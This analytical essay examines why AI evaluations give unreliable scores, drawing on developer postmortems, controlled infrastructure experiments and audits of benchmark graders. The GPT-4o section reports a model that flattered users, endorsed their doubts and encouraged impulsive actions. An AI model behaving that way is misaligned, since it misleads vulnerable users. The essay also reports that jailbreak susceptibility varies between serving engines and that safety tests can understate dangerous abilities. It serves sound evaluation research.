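| Promised in September 2025 | What happened in March and April 2026 | Promised in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations that more reliably tell a working system from a broken one | The evaluations chosen for the brevity instruction showed no regression | A broad set of evaluations for each model whenever the system prompt changes, including tests of single lines |
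| Continuous quality evaluations on the systems customers use | Evaluations did not at first reproduce the complaints, and staff were using different versions of Claude Code | More staff on the exact public version, gradual releases, and a period of observation for risky changes |
| Better tools for investigating users' reports | Engineers took over a week to find the caching bug | Automated code review that can see more of the code, and new tools for auditing prompt changes |

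Anthropic's 2025 promises were mostly about serving, and the 2026 faults arose in a product that runs on top of its serving systems, so the faults are not good evidence that it broke those promises. When the new complaints came in, Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API and serving systems were working properly, whereas in 2025 it took weeks to find out that they weren't. The new evaluations may explain why the check was faster, although Anthropic doesn't say so.

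The promises closely follow the faults. After misrouted requests, Anthropic promised evaluations on production servers, and after a harmful line in a prompt, it promised evaluations of prompts. This is sensible, but it means the next new kind of change may not be evaluated until something goes wrong. The 2026 list also requires more sustained effort, because somebody has to run and interpret a broad set of evaluations every time the prompt changes. Repenning and Sterman's capability trap suggests that such work will lapse when deadlines tighten, and Anthropic has published no figures showing whether it has.

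### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) treats this as a safety problem, particularly for users with poor mental health.

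OpenAI meant the update to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

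An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66 if users' ratings make up 20% of the total, but the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68 if they make up 40%. The preference flips when that share passes one third, and an engineer who tested several small changes one at a time might never have crossed that point.

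Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had just added to the training. If those ratings favour flattery, a model that learns to flatter will also do well in the test, however many users it includes.

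Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back the update, and released it because users in the test had responded well. It now says that decision was wrong.

OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy, though it had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for models discouraged the behaviour. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mostly to track long-term progress.

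After two days of monitoring, including user feedback, OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong with the new model. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users had the new model for about five days at most. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, block a launch for poor behaviour even when the A/B results look good, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

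Engineers have long written postmortems about outages. Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's account of a fault in a model's personality to a good outage postmortem. OpenAI's promise to let poor model behaviour block a launch gives evaluators nearly the authority that an on-call engineer has during an outage. The promise costs little money, but an executive with a launch date has to be willing to honour it.

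### Would a larger budget have helped?

These companies could have afforded more evaluation. Downing (2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Research took a larger share than serving, as in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, so the demands of serving alone can't explain the missing tests.

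The sycophantic update is the strongest evidence of neglect. OpenAI knew about the risk and had people studying related problems, but nobody had turned their work into a test that a new model had to pass. That shows a lack of ownership, and probably of priority. The brevity instruction is also fairly good evidence, because Anthropic found the harm soon after it used a broader set of evaluations. Either that set already existed in March and the company hadn't run it, or engineers took at most a few weeks to assemble it during the investigation.

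The caching bug is evidence against this. It also got past code review and unit tests, which software companies have spent decades learning to do, so a better evaluation harness might well have made no difference. Still, much of the difficulty arose because Anthropic's employees were not running the same version as the public. Using the public version more often would have been less convenient for employees and reduced their early access to new features, but it would have cost very little. Similarly, according to OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident, the company had run evaluations with certain safeguards disabled to measure its models' full abilities, and the safeguards it used in production would have detected the incident.

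Even a well-funded evaluation team can't test as many sessions as users run, so the fact that users noticed these faults first is only limited evidence of neglect. Suppose a fault spoils one session in 500. A test of 200 sessions has only a one in three chance of including a spoiled one, while a million sessions a day produce 2,000 of them, and some of those users will complain. The evaluation team can make complaints more useful by recording which version of the model, prompt and server each user had, so that engineers can look for a pattern. Anthropic lacked a clear way to do this in 2025.

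Relying on users to notice problems may also work less well as they leave agents to run unattended. A commenter quoted by InfoQ said that a person working with Claude Code sees a drop in quality and can correct it, but in an automated process the damage may not appear until several tasks later.

These accounts suggest that the companies lacked someone whose job was to ask what a particular change might break, and who could insist on an answer before release. They give less support to the broader claim that evaluation was underfunded, because most of the missing tests needed few resources to run. Even such a person might not have caught the caching bug.

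### The failures nobody publishes

Outside researchers can study only disclosed failures, and companies are most likely to disclose the ones that users have already noticed. Suppose a developer introduces 100 faults in a year and its evaluations catch 95 before release. Users notice three of the remaining five, and the company publishes a postmortem for each of those three. Every public report then describes a fault that the evaluations missed, even though they caught nearly all of them. If the evaluations had caught only 40, more faults would have escaped, but the published reports would look much the same.

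Anyone using the product can see sycophancy or stray Thai characters. But users might not complain if a model became slightly more willing to help with a dangerous request, or slightly worse at refusing to deceive, and those who benefited would have good reason to keep quiet. A developer depends much more on its own tests to catch faults like these.

The reports also do not allow a fair comparison of companies. Anthropic accounts for six of the seven changes partly because it chose to describe them in detail, and a developer that published nothing would appear to have no faults. Reports would be more informative if developers stated how many regressions their evaluations had caught before release and how many they had learned about from users. Developers that had kept a record of the regressions they caught could publish these figures without revealing much about their models.

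## What controlled experiments show about infrastructure and scores

Experimenters can measure how infrastructure affects scores without waiting for a company to disclose a fault. They keep the model fixed, deliberately change one part of the infrastructure, and see how far the score moves. Several groups have done this with memory limits, time limits, scaffolds and serving software. Their results show how much uncontrolled infrastructure can distort a measurement, but not why anyone left it uncontrolled. The reason could be neglect, ignorance or a sensible judgement that the error didn't matter.

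### Memory limits

The most careful of these experiments began when Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster and got scores that differed from those on the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of sandbox errors that mostly had nothing to do with the model's ability. The cause was how the cluster enforced memory limits.

An operator sets two memory levels for a sandbox: the guaranteed allocation, which the machine reserves for it, and the hard limit, at which the machine shuts it down. Terminal-Bench recommends one figure for each task, and Anthropic's cluster used that figure for both levels. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let runs briefly exceed the recommended figure.

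Suppose the recommended memory is 2 GB, and an agent's program uses 1.8 GB except for one second, when it unpacks a file and needs 2.3 GB. If the guarantee and the limit are both 2 GB, the run ends there, even if the agent was about to succeed. With a 6 GB limit the run continues, and the operator can leave the guarantee at 2 GB because the sandboxes on a machine rarely all peak at once.

Anthropic tried six settings, from a strictly enforced limit to no limit, and kept the Claude model, the evaluation harness and the tasks the same. The table shows three of the settings.

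| Hard limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the specification | 5.8% | |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The main effect of extra memory, up to three times the specification, is to prevent crashes. If memory had no effect on the score, chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed about 40% of the time, so the change in score over this range was not statistically significant. As noted earlier, Anthropic found that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. But errors fell by 3.7 points and the score rose by about 2, so as many as half of the runs saved from crashing may have succeeded. The experiment couldn't distinguish a gain of that size from no gain.

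Beyond that point, extra memory makes the benchmark easier. Infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so most of the rise must have come from runs that Anthropic had not counted as infrastructure errors. With more memory, agents could install large packages, start expensive programs and run demanding tests.

One Terminal-Bench task, for example, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the sandbox runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any solution code. Other models implement the mathematics themselves and need little memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that use less memory, while a generous one lets both approaches work. Either limit can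 be reasonable, but developers who choose different limits give their models different tests.

The effect was smaller on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each at several memory settings, and the score was only 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. More memory also raised Terminal-Bench scores for other Claude models by varying amounts, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies. It noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, which could add to these differences, but it hasn't measured that effect.

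Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both numbers, with the hard limit high enough to prevent most crashes but not so high that scores rise significantly. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that limit was about three times the specification. Terminal-Bench adopted this calibration method for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points until developers document and match their settings.

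In this case, Anthropic's engineers could compare their scores with a public leaderboard. A developer's private safety test usually has no such reference, so an artificially low score could go undetected for a long time.

### Time limits

Time limits can have an even larger effect. Buchanan and colleagues gave agents up to 32 times the usual time on Terminal-Bench. Under the standard limits, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the company's own scaffold, Codex, than with a simple one, Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when the agents had more time. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's higher scores under the standard limits came mainly from making the models faster rather than more capable.

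At the standard time limits, more than half of all failed runs timed out. The share was 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI, but the two ran different models, so this isn't a fair comparison of scaffolds. In a benchmark score, a timeout counts the same as any other failure. At the longest limits, few runs timed out except with some small models, and the tasks still unsolved were mostly beyond the agents' abilities.

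Whether a strict time limit is a mistake depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A customer may reasonably prefer an agent that finishes quickly. Someone testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack should care much less about speed, because an attacker can wait. Slow servers also use up agents' time, so a safety test run on them could make a model look safer than it is.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) removed the memory and time limits together and found that Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores rose by roughly 5 to 10 points across models. They can't say how much of the rise came from removing each limit. They also point out that most developers publish scores from runs with the limits, while the published scores for Alibaba's Qwen models come from runs without them. A reader comparing the two could mistake a difference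 in settings for a difference in ability.

### Running the same test ten times

Scores vary even when nobody changes any settings. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers have checked. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran the whole benchmark ten times for each of the twelve combinations, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Temperature controls how randomly the server picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. The table gives five of the combinations.

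| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average score | Lowest of ten | Highest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% | 65.0% |

Across all twelve combinations, the gap between the lowest and highest score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A researcher who ran Qwen3-32B once at temperature zero, made a useless change and ran it again could have seen the score rise by more than 5 points.

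The gap between extremes grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of spread. Its median was 1.5 points. In the earlier standard-error formula, this corresponds to an average within-task variance of about 0.11, close to the 0.1 used in the examples. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine complete benchmark runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

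The variation starts early in a run. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent typically produced different text by the fifth token at temperature 1.0, and stayed identical until the 56th at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to change the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Both runs produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one planned to search for the relevant code and looked in a single file, while the other planned to check the source code and searched a whole directory. The first run put its change in the wrong place and broke the program, and the second read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

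Some of this randomness is deliberate, because at temperatures above zero the server samples its output randomly. But the scores varied at least as much at temperature zero, where the remaining causes are the serving software and the test environment. Infrastructure alone can therefore make scores as unstable as deliberate random sampling does. All three models are open-weight and none is at the frontier, so scores for the strongest models may vary by a different amount.

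An average score can also be stable while results on individual tasks vary. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early scaffold for fixing software, reports scores between 17.3% and 18.7% for six runs with GPT-4, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. Yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once in the six runs, nearly twice its average score. Such variation also occurs outside coding. In one task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same model scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1 from identical starting conditions, though this case is probably not typical.

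Safety evaluators often care more about individual tasks than averages. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved an average of 34.4% of its tasks per attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If the tasks had been dangerous, 52.9% would have been the relevant figure, since a criminal can try again.

### The same model in different scaffolds

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% with a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this as evidence that scaffolds can matter more than models. The six leading models, including Opus 4.5, span only 4.9 points when they all use SEAL, about half the 9.5-point gap between Opus 4.5's two scores. These figures come from a leaderboard run by a software vendor, Morph, and different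 teams built the scaffolds with different budgets, so the comparison doesn't isolate what caused the gain.

They therefore also ran a controlled test of three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold could not recover from errors. The improved one trimmed the model's working context to what was relevant and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked each step, detected repetitive loops and could return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs.

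| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5. They calculate that scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance as models. That ratio is weak evidence about scaffolds in general, because they chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. If the variance within tasks is 0.1, two runs of 100 tasks give a 95% margin of about 6 points on a difference between scores. The gains from the full scaffold exceed this margin for all three models, but none of the differences between models does. The evidence for a scaffold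 effect is therefore convincing, but the changes in the models' ranking could be due to chance.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, October 2026) tested four models with four widely used scaffolds on up to six benchmarks, with four attempts at each task. The analysis covered 52,168 runs, including some from additional tests. The next table gives some of the results on two benchmarks. SWE-bench-45 consists of the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that should take an experienced developer at least an hour, and LOCA-Bench tests planning over very long contexts.

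| Model and scaffold | SWE-bench-45 | LOCA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3, OpenCode | 62.8% | 21.0% |
| MiniMax M3, Codex CLI | 30.6% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenCode | 32.2% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Codex CLI | 36.1% | 50.7% |

For MiniMax M3, switching from OpenCode to Codex CLI halves the score on one benchmark and quadruples it on the other, so an evaluator can't correct for the scaffold by subtracting a fixed amount. The switch also changes which model looks better on LOCA-Bench, where DeepSeek leads by 10 points with OpenCode and trails by 36 with Codex CLI. Both gaps are too large to be noise under the same assumption about variance. DeepSeek's 5.5-point lead on SWE-bench-45 with Codex CLI is less certain.

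Counting infrastructure errors would not have exposed the worst combinations. The Shanghai researchers recorded how often a run ended normally with a result the grader could use, whether or not it was correct. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that lasts several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 with Codex CLI produced such a result in every run but averaged only 12 out of 100. With OpenCode, it did so in just 88% of runs but scored 70.

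Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence that a competent outside team can often reproduce published scores, at least within the margin of error of five runs. They built one scaffold, ran 38 models with it, and matched or exceeded the published score in 61 of 66 cases. But the scaffold needed small adjustments for different families of model. Telling Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls encouraged them to check their work, whereas Gemini and Grok models often responded by making empty calls until they reached the number. In 17 cases the new scaffold clearly beat the published score, which suggests that developers don't always get the best performance from their own models.

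A company that sells an agent should test the scaffold it sells, but it shouldn't treat the result as a fact about the model alone. That mistake could be serious in a test for dangerous abilities, because a user with a better scaffold might get much more out of the model than the developer did.

### The same weights on different serving software

Serving software can change a model's answers even without an agent or a sandbox. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on five serving engines and a standard reference program, using the same prompts, numerical precision and GPU type. They set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time.

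The largest difference was 16.6 points. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B answered 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly on the reference program and 61.9% on Ollama, an engine popular for running models on personal computers. The median gap between the best and worst software was 3.3 points across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The gap exceeded 10 points in only two combinations, and Ollama had the lowest score in both.

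Pape and colleagues trace the differences to two kinds of cause. Some engines process the model's probabilities with different default settings, which an evaluator can correct after noticing them. Others use optimisations that slightly change the arithmetic. Neither cause is visible if the evaluator records only the model's name, and few of the 35,000 machine-learning papers the researchers surveyed reported the serving software.

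The same DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards also varied by 8.9 points between engines. A developer that tested a model on one engine and served it on another could therefore release a model that was less safe than it appeared in testing. The models tested were small, with up to 30 billion parameters, and large developers mostly use their own serving software, so the size of the effect at a frontier company is unknown.

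### How batch size changes an answer

At temperature zero, a server should give the same answer to the same question every time, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows that answers vary mainly because the number of other requests in the batch varies. The paper also shows that the usual explanation, that a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. If a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times, the results are identical to the last digit.

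The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

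A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step. When a batch contains many requests, the GPU can stay busy by giving each core a complete sum. When it contains only a few, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and combines the results. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions and thus the rounding, which shifts the model's probabilities very slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the shift can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different.

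Users can't control the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. Pape and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The researchers sent one request at a time, which kept the batch size constant. Excluding those on one engine, most combinations gave exactly the same score when the benchmark was repeated.

Thinking Machines tested the effect by asking Qwen3-235B to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Other differences appeared later in the text.

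The company then rewrote the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical. The table shows how much the change slowed generation, measured with a smaller model producing 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens on one GPU.

| Serving software | Time for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| vLLM with its default settings | 26 seconds |
| First version with identical outputs | 55 seconds |
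| Version with a faster attention operation | 42 seconds |

Making measurement repeatable made serving less efficient. The better version took 62% longer, so each token would need about 62% more GPU time. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise it, and a specialist team could probably reduce the slowdown. The developers of SGLang, another open-source serving engine, soon added a similar mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the new mode produced only one in every test.

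A team responsible for the cost of serving would be right to reject a 62% increase for ordinary traffic, because few customers would notice the benefit. But evaluators could use the slower software only for their tests, which would add roughly $6,000 to an evaluation that needs $10,000 of GPU time. Somebody would still have to maintain a second version of the serving software, which could be harder to arrange than the money.

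Identical outputs are most useful for finding faults. If an engineer changes a memory limit and the score moves by 2 points, the difference could normally be random variation, but a fixed serving path and an equally repeatable sandbox rule that out. Repeatable scores can still be inaccurate. A model that would solve a task half the time under ordinary conditions will now pass every time or fail every time, so the evaluator can't learn how reliable the model is by repeating the test.

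Batch effects may also be too small to matter for some safety tests. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tests whether a model's refusals of harmful requests change under different batch conditions. Changing the mix of requests in a batch had no detectable overall effect, though the test could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 points. A few individual answers did change, more often towards unsafe ones, and these changes disappeared when the researchers used software that gives the same results for every batch size. Customers would still be using the ordinary software, so an evaluator who tested only the repeatable version would miss those rare unsafe answers. A developer therefore needs to test both.

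## What audits of evaluation code have found

Auditors read the code of a benchmark or harness, run it on cases where they already know the right answer, and look for wrong verdicts. These are either false fails, where the system records a successful attempt as a failure, or false passes, where it records a failed attempt as a success. Audits have found many of both, mostly in public benchmarks, because outsiders can't read developers' private harnesses.

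### Testing a model through a customer's connection

Kapoor and colleagues list twelve practical hurdles they met while building the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Eight come from renting models through services built for paying customers. For example, rate-limit failures were silent and counted as wrong answers, and Together AI replaced a model without changing its name.

A model's numerical precision could also change between calls. OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to other providers, could by default send one call to an 8-bit copy of a model and the next to a 4-bit copy, and an evaluator would see the same model name both times. An 8-bit number can take up to 256 values and a 4-bit number up to 16, so the 4-bit copy is cheaper to run but approximates the original weights less accurately.

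When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed an option that many scaffolds relied on, and those scaffolds stopped working until someone rewrote them. Settings with the same name can also mean different things across providers. In one software library, "high" reasoning effort gave Anthropic's models 4,096 reasoning tokens, while OpenAI doesn't publish how many its own setting allows.

Most of this makes sense for customers. Rate limits stop one user from crowding out the rest. Someone running a chatbot may be glad to get a better DeepSeek model on the day it comes out, but an evaluator needs the model to stay the same. A developer testing its own model knows which weights and precision it is using, so these problems are better evidence of the difficulties outside testers face than of neglect inside a developer.

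Three other hurdles arose in the evaluation software and the tasks. Weave, the library that logged each call and its cost, had a bug that took months to fix, even though the team could talk directly to Weave's engineers. LiteLLM, which translates between different companies' interfaces, identified reasoning models by checking for the names of OpenAI's o-series, so it couldn't use GPT-5's reasoning until someone updated it. AssistantBench, a test of web research, includes an instruction not to guess, and some models then withheld answers they had found. The remaining hurdle is that freezing every library version makes results repeatable, but the old versions soon don't work with new models.

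The team had a language model read 1,634 logs from three benchmarks to see how often agents ran into technical barriers. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one, such as a crashed browser or a missing package. These barriers did not necessarily cause the failures. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, 28% of successful runs also met a barrier, compared with 44% of failed ones. The team could not afford to restart each failed run from the point where it hit a barrier, so it could not determine how many would otherwise have succeeded.

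### Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 was checked more than most benchmarks. Before its release, people and language models reviewed the tasks, and testers looked for ways to cheat. Users still filed more than 50 defect reports within months of the release.

Buchanan and colleagues used a set of AI agents to look for faults in the benchmark's tasks. One gathered evidence about each task from its files, earlier runs and users' reports. Another diagnosed the fault and drafted a repair. A third ran the task's reference solution, a known correct answer, and challenged the diagnosis. The benchmark's maintainers then decided what to change. Judging by the agents' accuracy figures, they flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers revised, so the work still needed people who understood the tasks.

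In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the tests did not match. One test script required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, but the instructions never mentioned this. Twelve tasks no longer behaved as they had at release because a software package, website or other outside resource had changed. Eight had unsuitable environments, often with memory or time limits so tight that even the reference solution barely stayed within them. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect.

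The table shows how the average pass rate of all the agents changed on six of the repaired tasks.

| Task | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program that is valid in both C and Python | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| Train an image classifier with an old software library | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| Write a program that is valid in both Rust and C | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| Split a neural network's computation across processors | 15.0% | 66.7% |
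| Outline cells in images | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| Fix overlong lines in a typeset document | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The first five tasks account for 63% of the total change in pass rates. Agents had often solved these tasks, but the tests rejected their solutions. No agent had passed the cell-outlining task before the maintainers repaired it, and more than half of the runs passed afterwards. If the task had tested a dangerous ability, evaluators would have reported that no model had that ability.

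The last task had the opposite fault. A broken build had left the test script with no correct answer to compare against, so it passed some outputs that the repaired script rejects.

The changes in pass rates raise the average score on the whole benchmark by about four points, and one of the 19 agents gained 12. The faults also wasted money. According to the conference abstract by Buchanan and colleagues, 28.8% of the tokens used in failed runs on the changed tasks went to problems that the repaired version shows are solvable.

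The order of the agents changed much less. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.958 between the old and new versions. The formula is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is how many places each one moved. With 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved one or two places. None moved more than three.

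Repairing a task also involves judgement. The Chinese developer Z.ai had already published its own corrected version of the benchmark. When an instruction and a test disagreed, Z.ai edited the instruction to state what the test checked, which can give the agent part of the answer. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. Both versions improve on the original, but their scores are not comparable.

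The audit is better evidence that a benchmark needs continuing maintenance than that its designers were careless, since they had checked so much beforehand. All twelve cases of drift broke the reference solution, so a scheduled job that reran the reference solutions would have caught them. The job would need few resources, but somebody would have to respond when it failed. Ordinary breakdowns were also common. When Buchanan and colleagues analysed why agents failed, they had to leave out about 27% of the runs because of crashed sandboxes, provider interruptions and similar errors.

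### Graders that pass the wrong answer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service. Its grader compares the database at the end of a conversation with the state it should be in, mostly without checking how the agent got there. This is quick and usually fair, but some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should then refuse, which leaves the database unchanged.

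Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, it outscored an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

Refusing is arguably the right answer on these tasks, and an agent that wrongly changes the ticket does fail. But the grader doesn't distinguish a refusal from a crash. If the sandbox crashes before the agent acts, the task counts as a pass, so infrastructure errors can raise a score as well as lower it.

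An evaluator can discover this by running an agent that does nothing, which needs no model calls and costs almost nothing. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) used that check on τ-bench along with several others, such as whether the reference solution passes and whether grading a run leaves the database unchanged. In one experiment, the full set of checks took about 11 minutes for the retail tasks and 25 for the airline tasks.

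Chen's audit found a subtler fault. To work out what the database should look like, the grader resets it and runs the reference solution, but never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect the first score, because the grader has already recorded the agent's result. However, Chen's own harness requested the score again after each conversation had ended, and the second time the grader compared the reference solution with itself.

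Chen replayed the recorded actions from 4,320 conversations on a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and no run changed from a failure to a success. Users of τ-bench had already reported that the grader altered the database. The effect on scores depended on how another team's harness used the grader, so someone reading either program alone could easily have missed the problem.

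Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar fault in a harness they built to compare AI agents on research tasks. One part was written in Python and another in Go. A default value in one part hid the verdict that the other had computed, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success. Gilda and Gilda found the fault only by examining the database in detail, after unit tests, tests of the combined system and inspection of the output had all missed it. They don't report how much it had raised the scores. A script designed to crash would probably have exposed the fault if someone had checked the final record.

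More recent benchmarks have the same kinds of problem. *Veritas* (2026) tested official graders on answers with known faults. On 36 of 106 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the grader gave full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes missing. On Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 tasks had a confirmed defect. The grader for one of these tasks accepted an analysis of survival times after the auditors had replaced the times with random numbers. MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its grader, which gave different verdicts on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks.

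False fails are also common. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. In 10.7% of them, the agent had completed the task but the grader had rejected the result. Another 4.7% came from broken tasks, including one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. The rate varied between benchmarks, from none of 24 failures on WorkArena to about a fifth on WebArena. The study covered only recorded failures, so it did not measure false passes.

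In the largest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate, 42.2%, compared with 14.1% for coding. People checked 56 of the major findings, fully confirming 73% and partly confirming another 18%. The 56 findings came from twelve prominent benchmarks, so the model could have been more or less accurate on the safety benchmarks.

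The high rate for safety benchmarks fits the theory that organisations neglect tests for harm to outsiders, but it doesn't show that these tests had less money or care. Medical benchmarks had almost as high a rate, at 41.5%, and Wang and colleagues associate high rates with complicated environments and grading. It is harder to write a grader for whether a reply is harmful than for whether a sum is correct.

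### How small errors affect a safety decision

Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that succeeds at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a test network, at least 20% of the time. A new model's true success rate is 20%, but the test infrastructure loses 6% of runs at random and counts them as failures. The measured rate is therefore 0.20 × 0.94 = 18.8%, and the developer releases the model without the safeguards.

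This error matters only near the threshold, since a model with a real rate above 21.3% would still measure over 20%. But more runs make the problem worse. With 500 runs, chance would lift the measured rate to 20% or more about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 runs it almost never would, so the developer would be more confident in the wrong answer.

The general formula has to include errors in both directions:

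measured rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

where

- p is the real success rate
- a is the share of successes that the system records as failures
- b is the share of failures that it records as successes.

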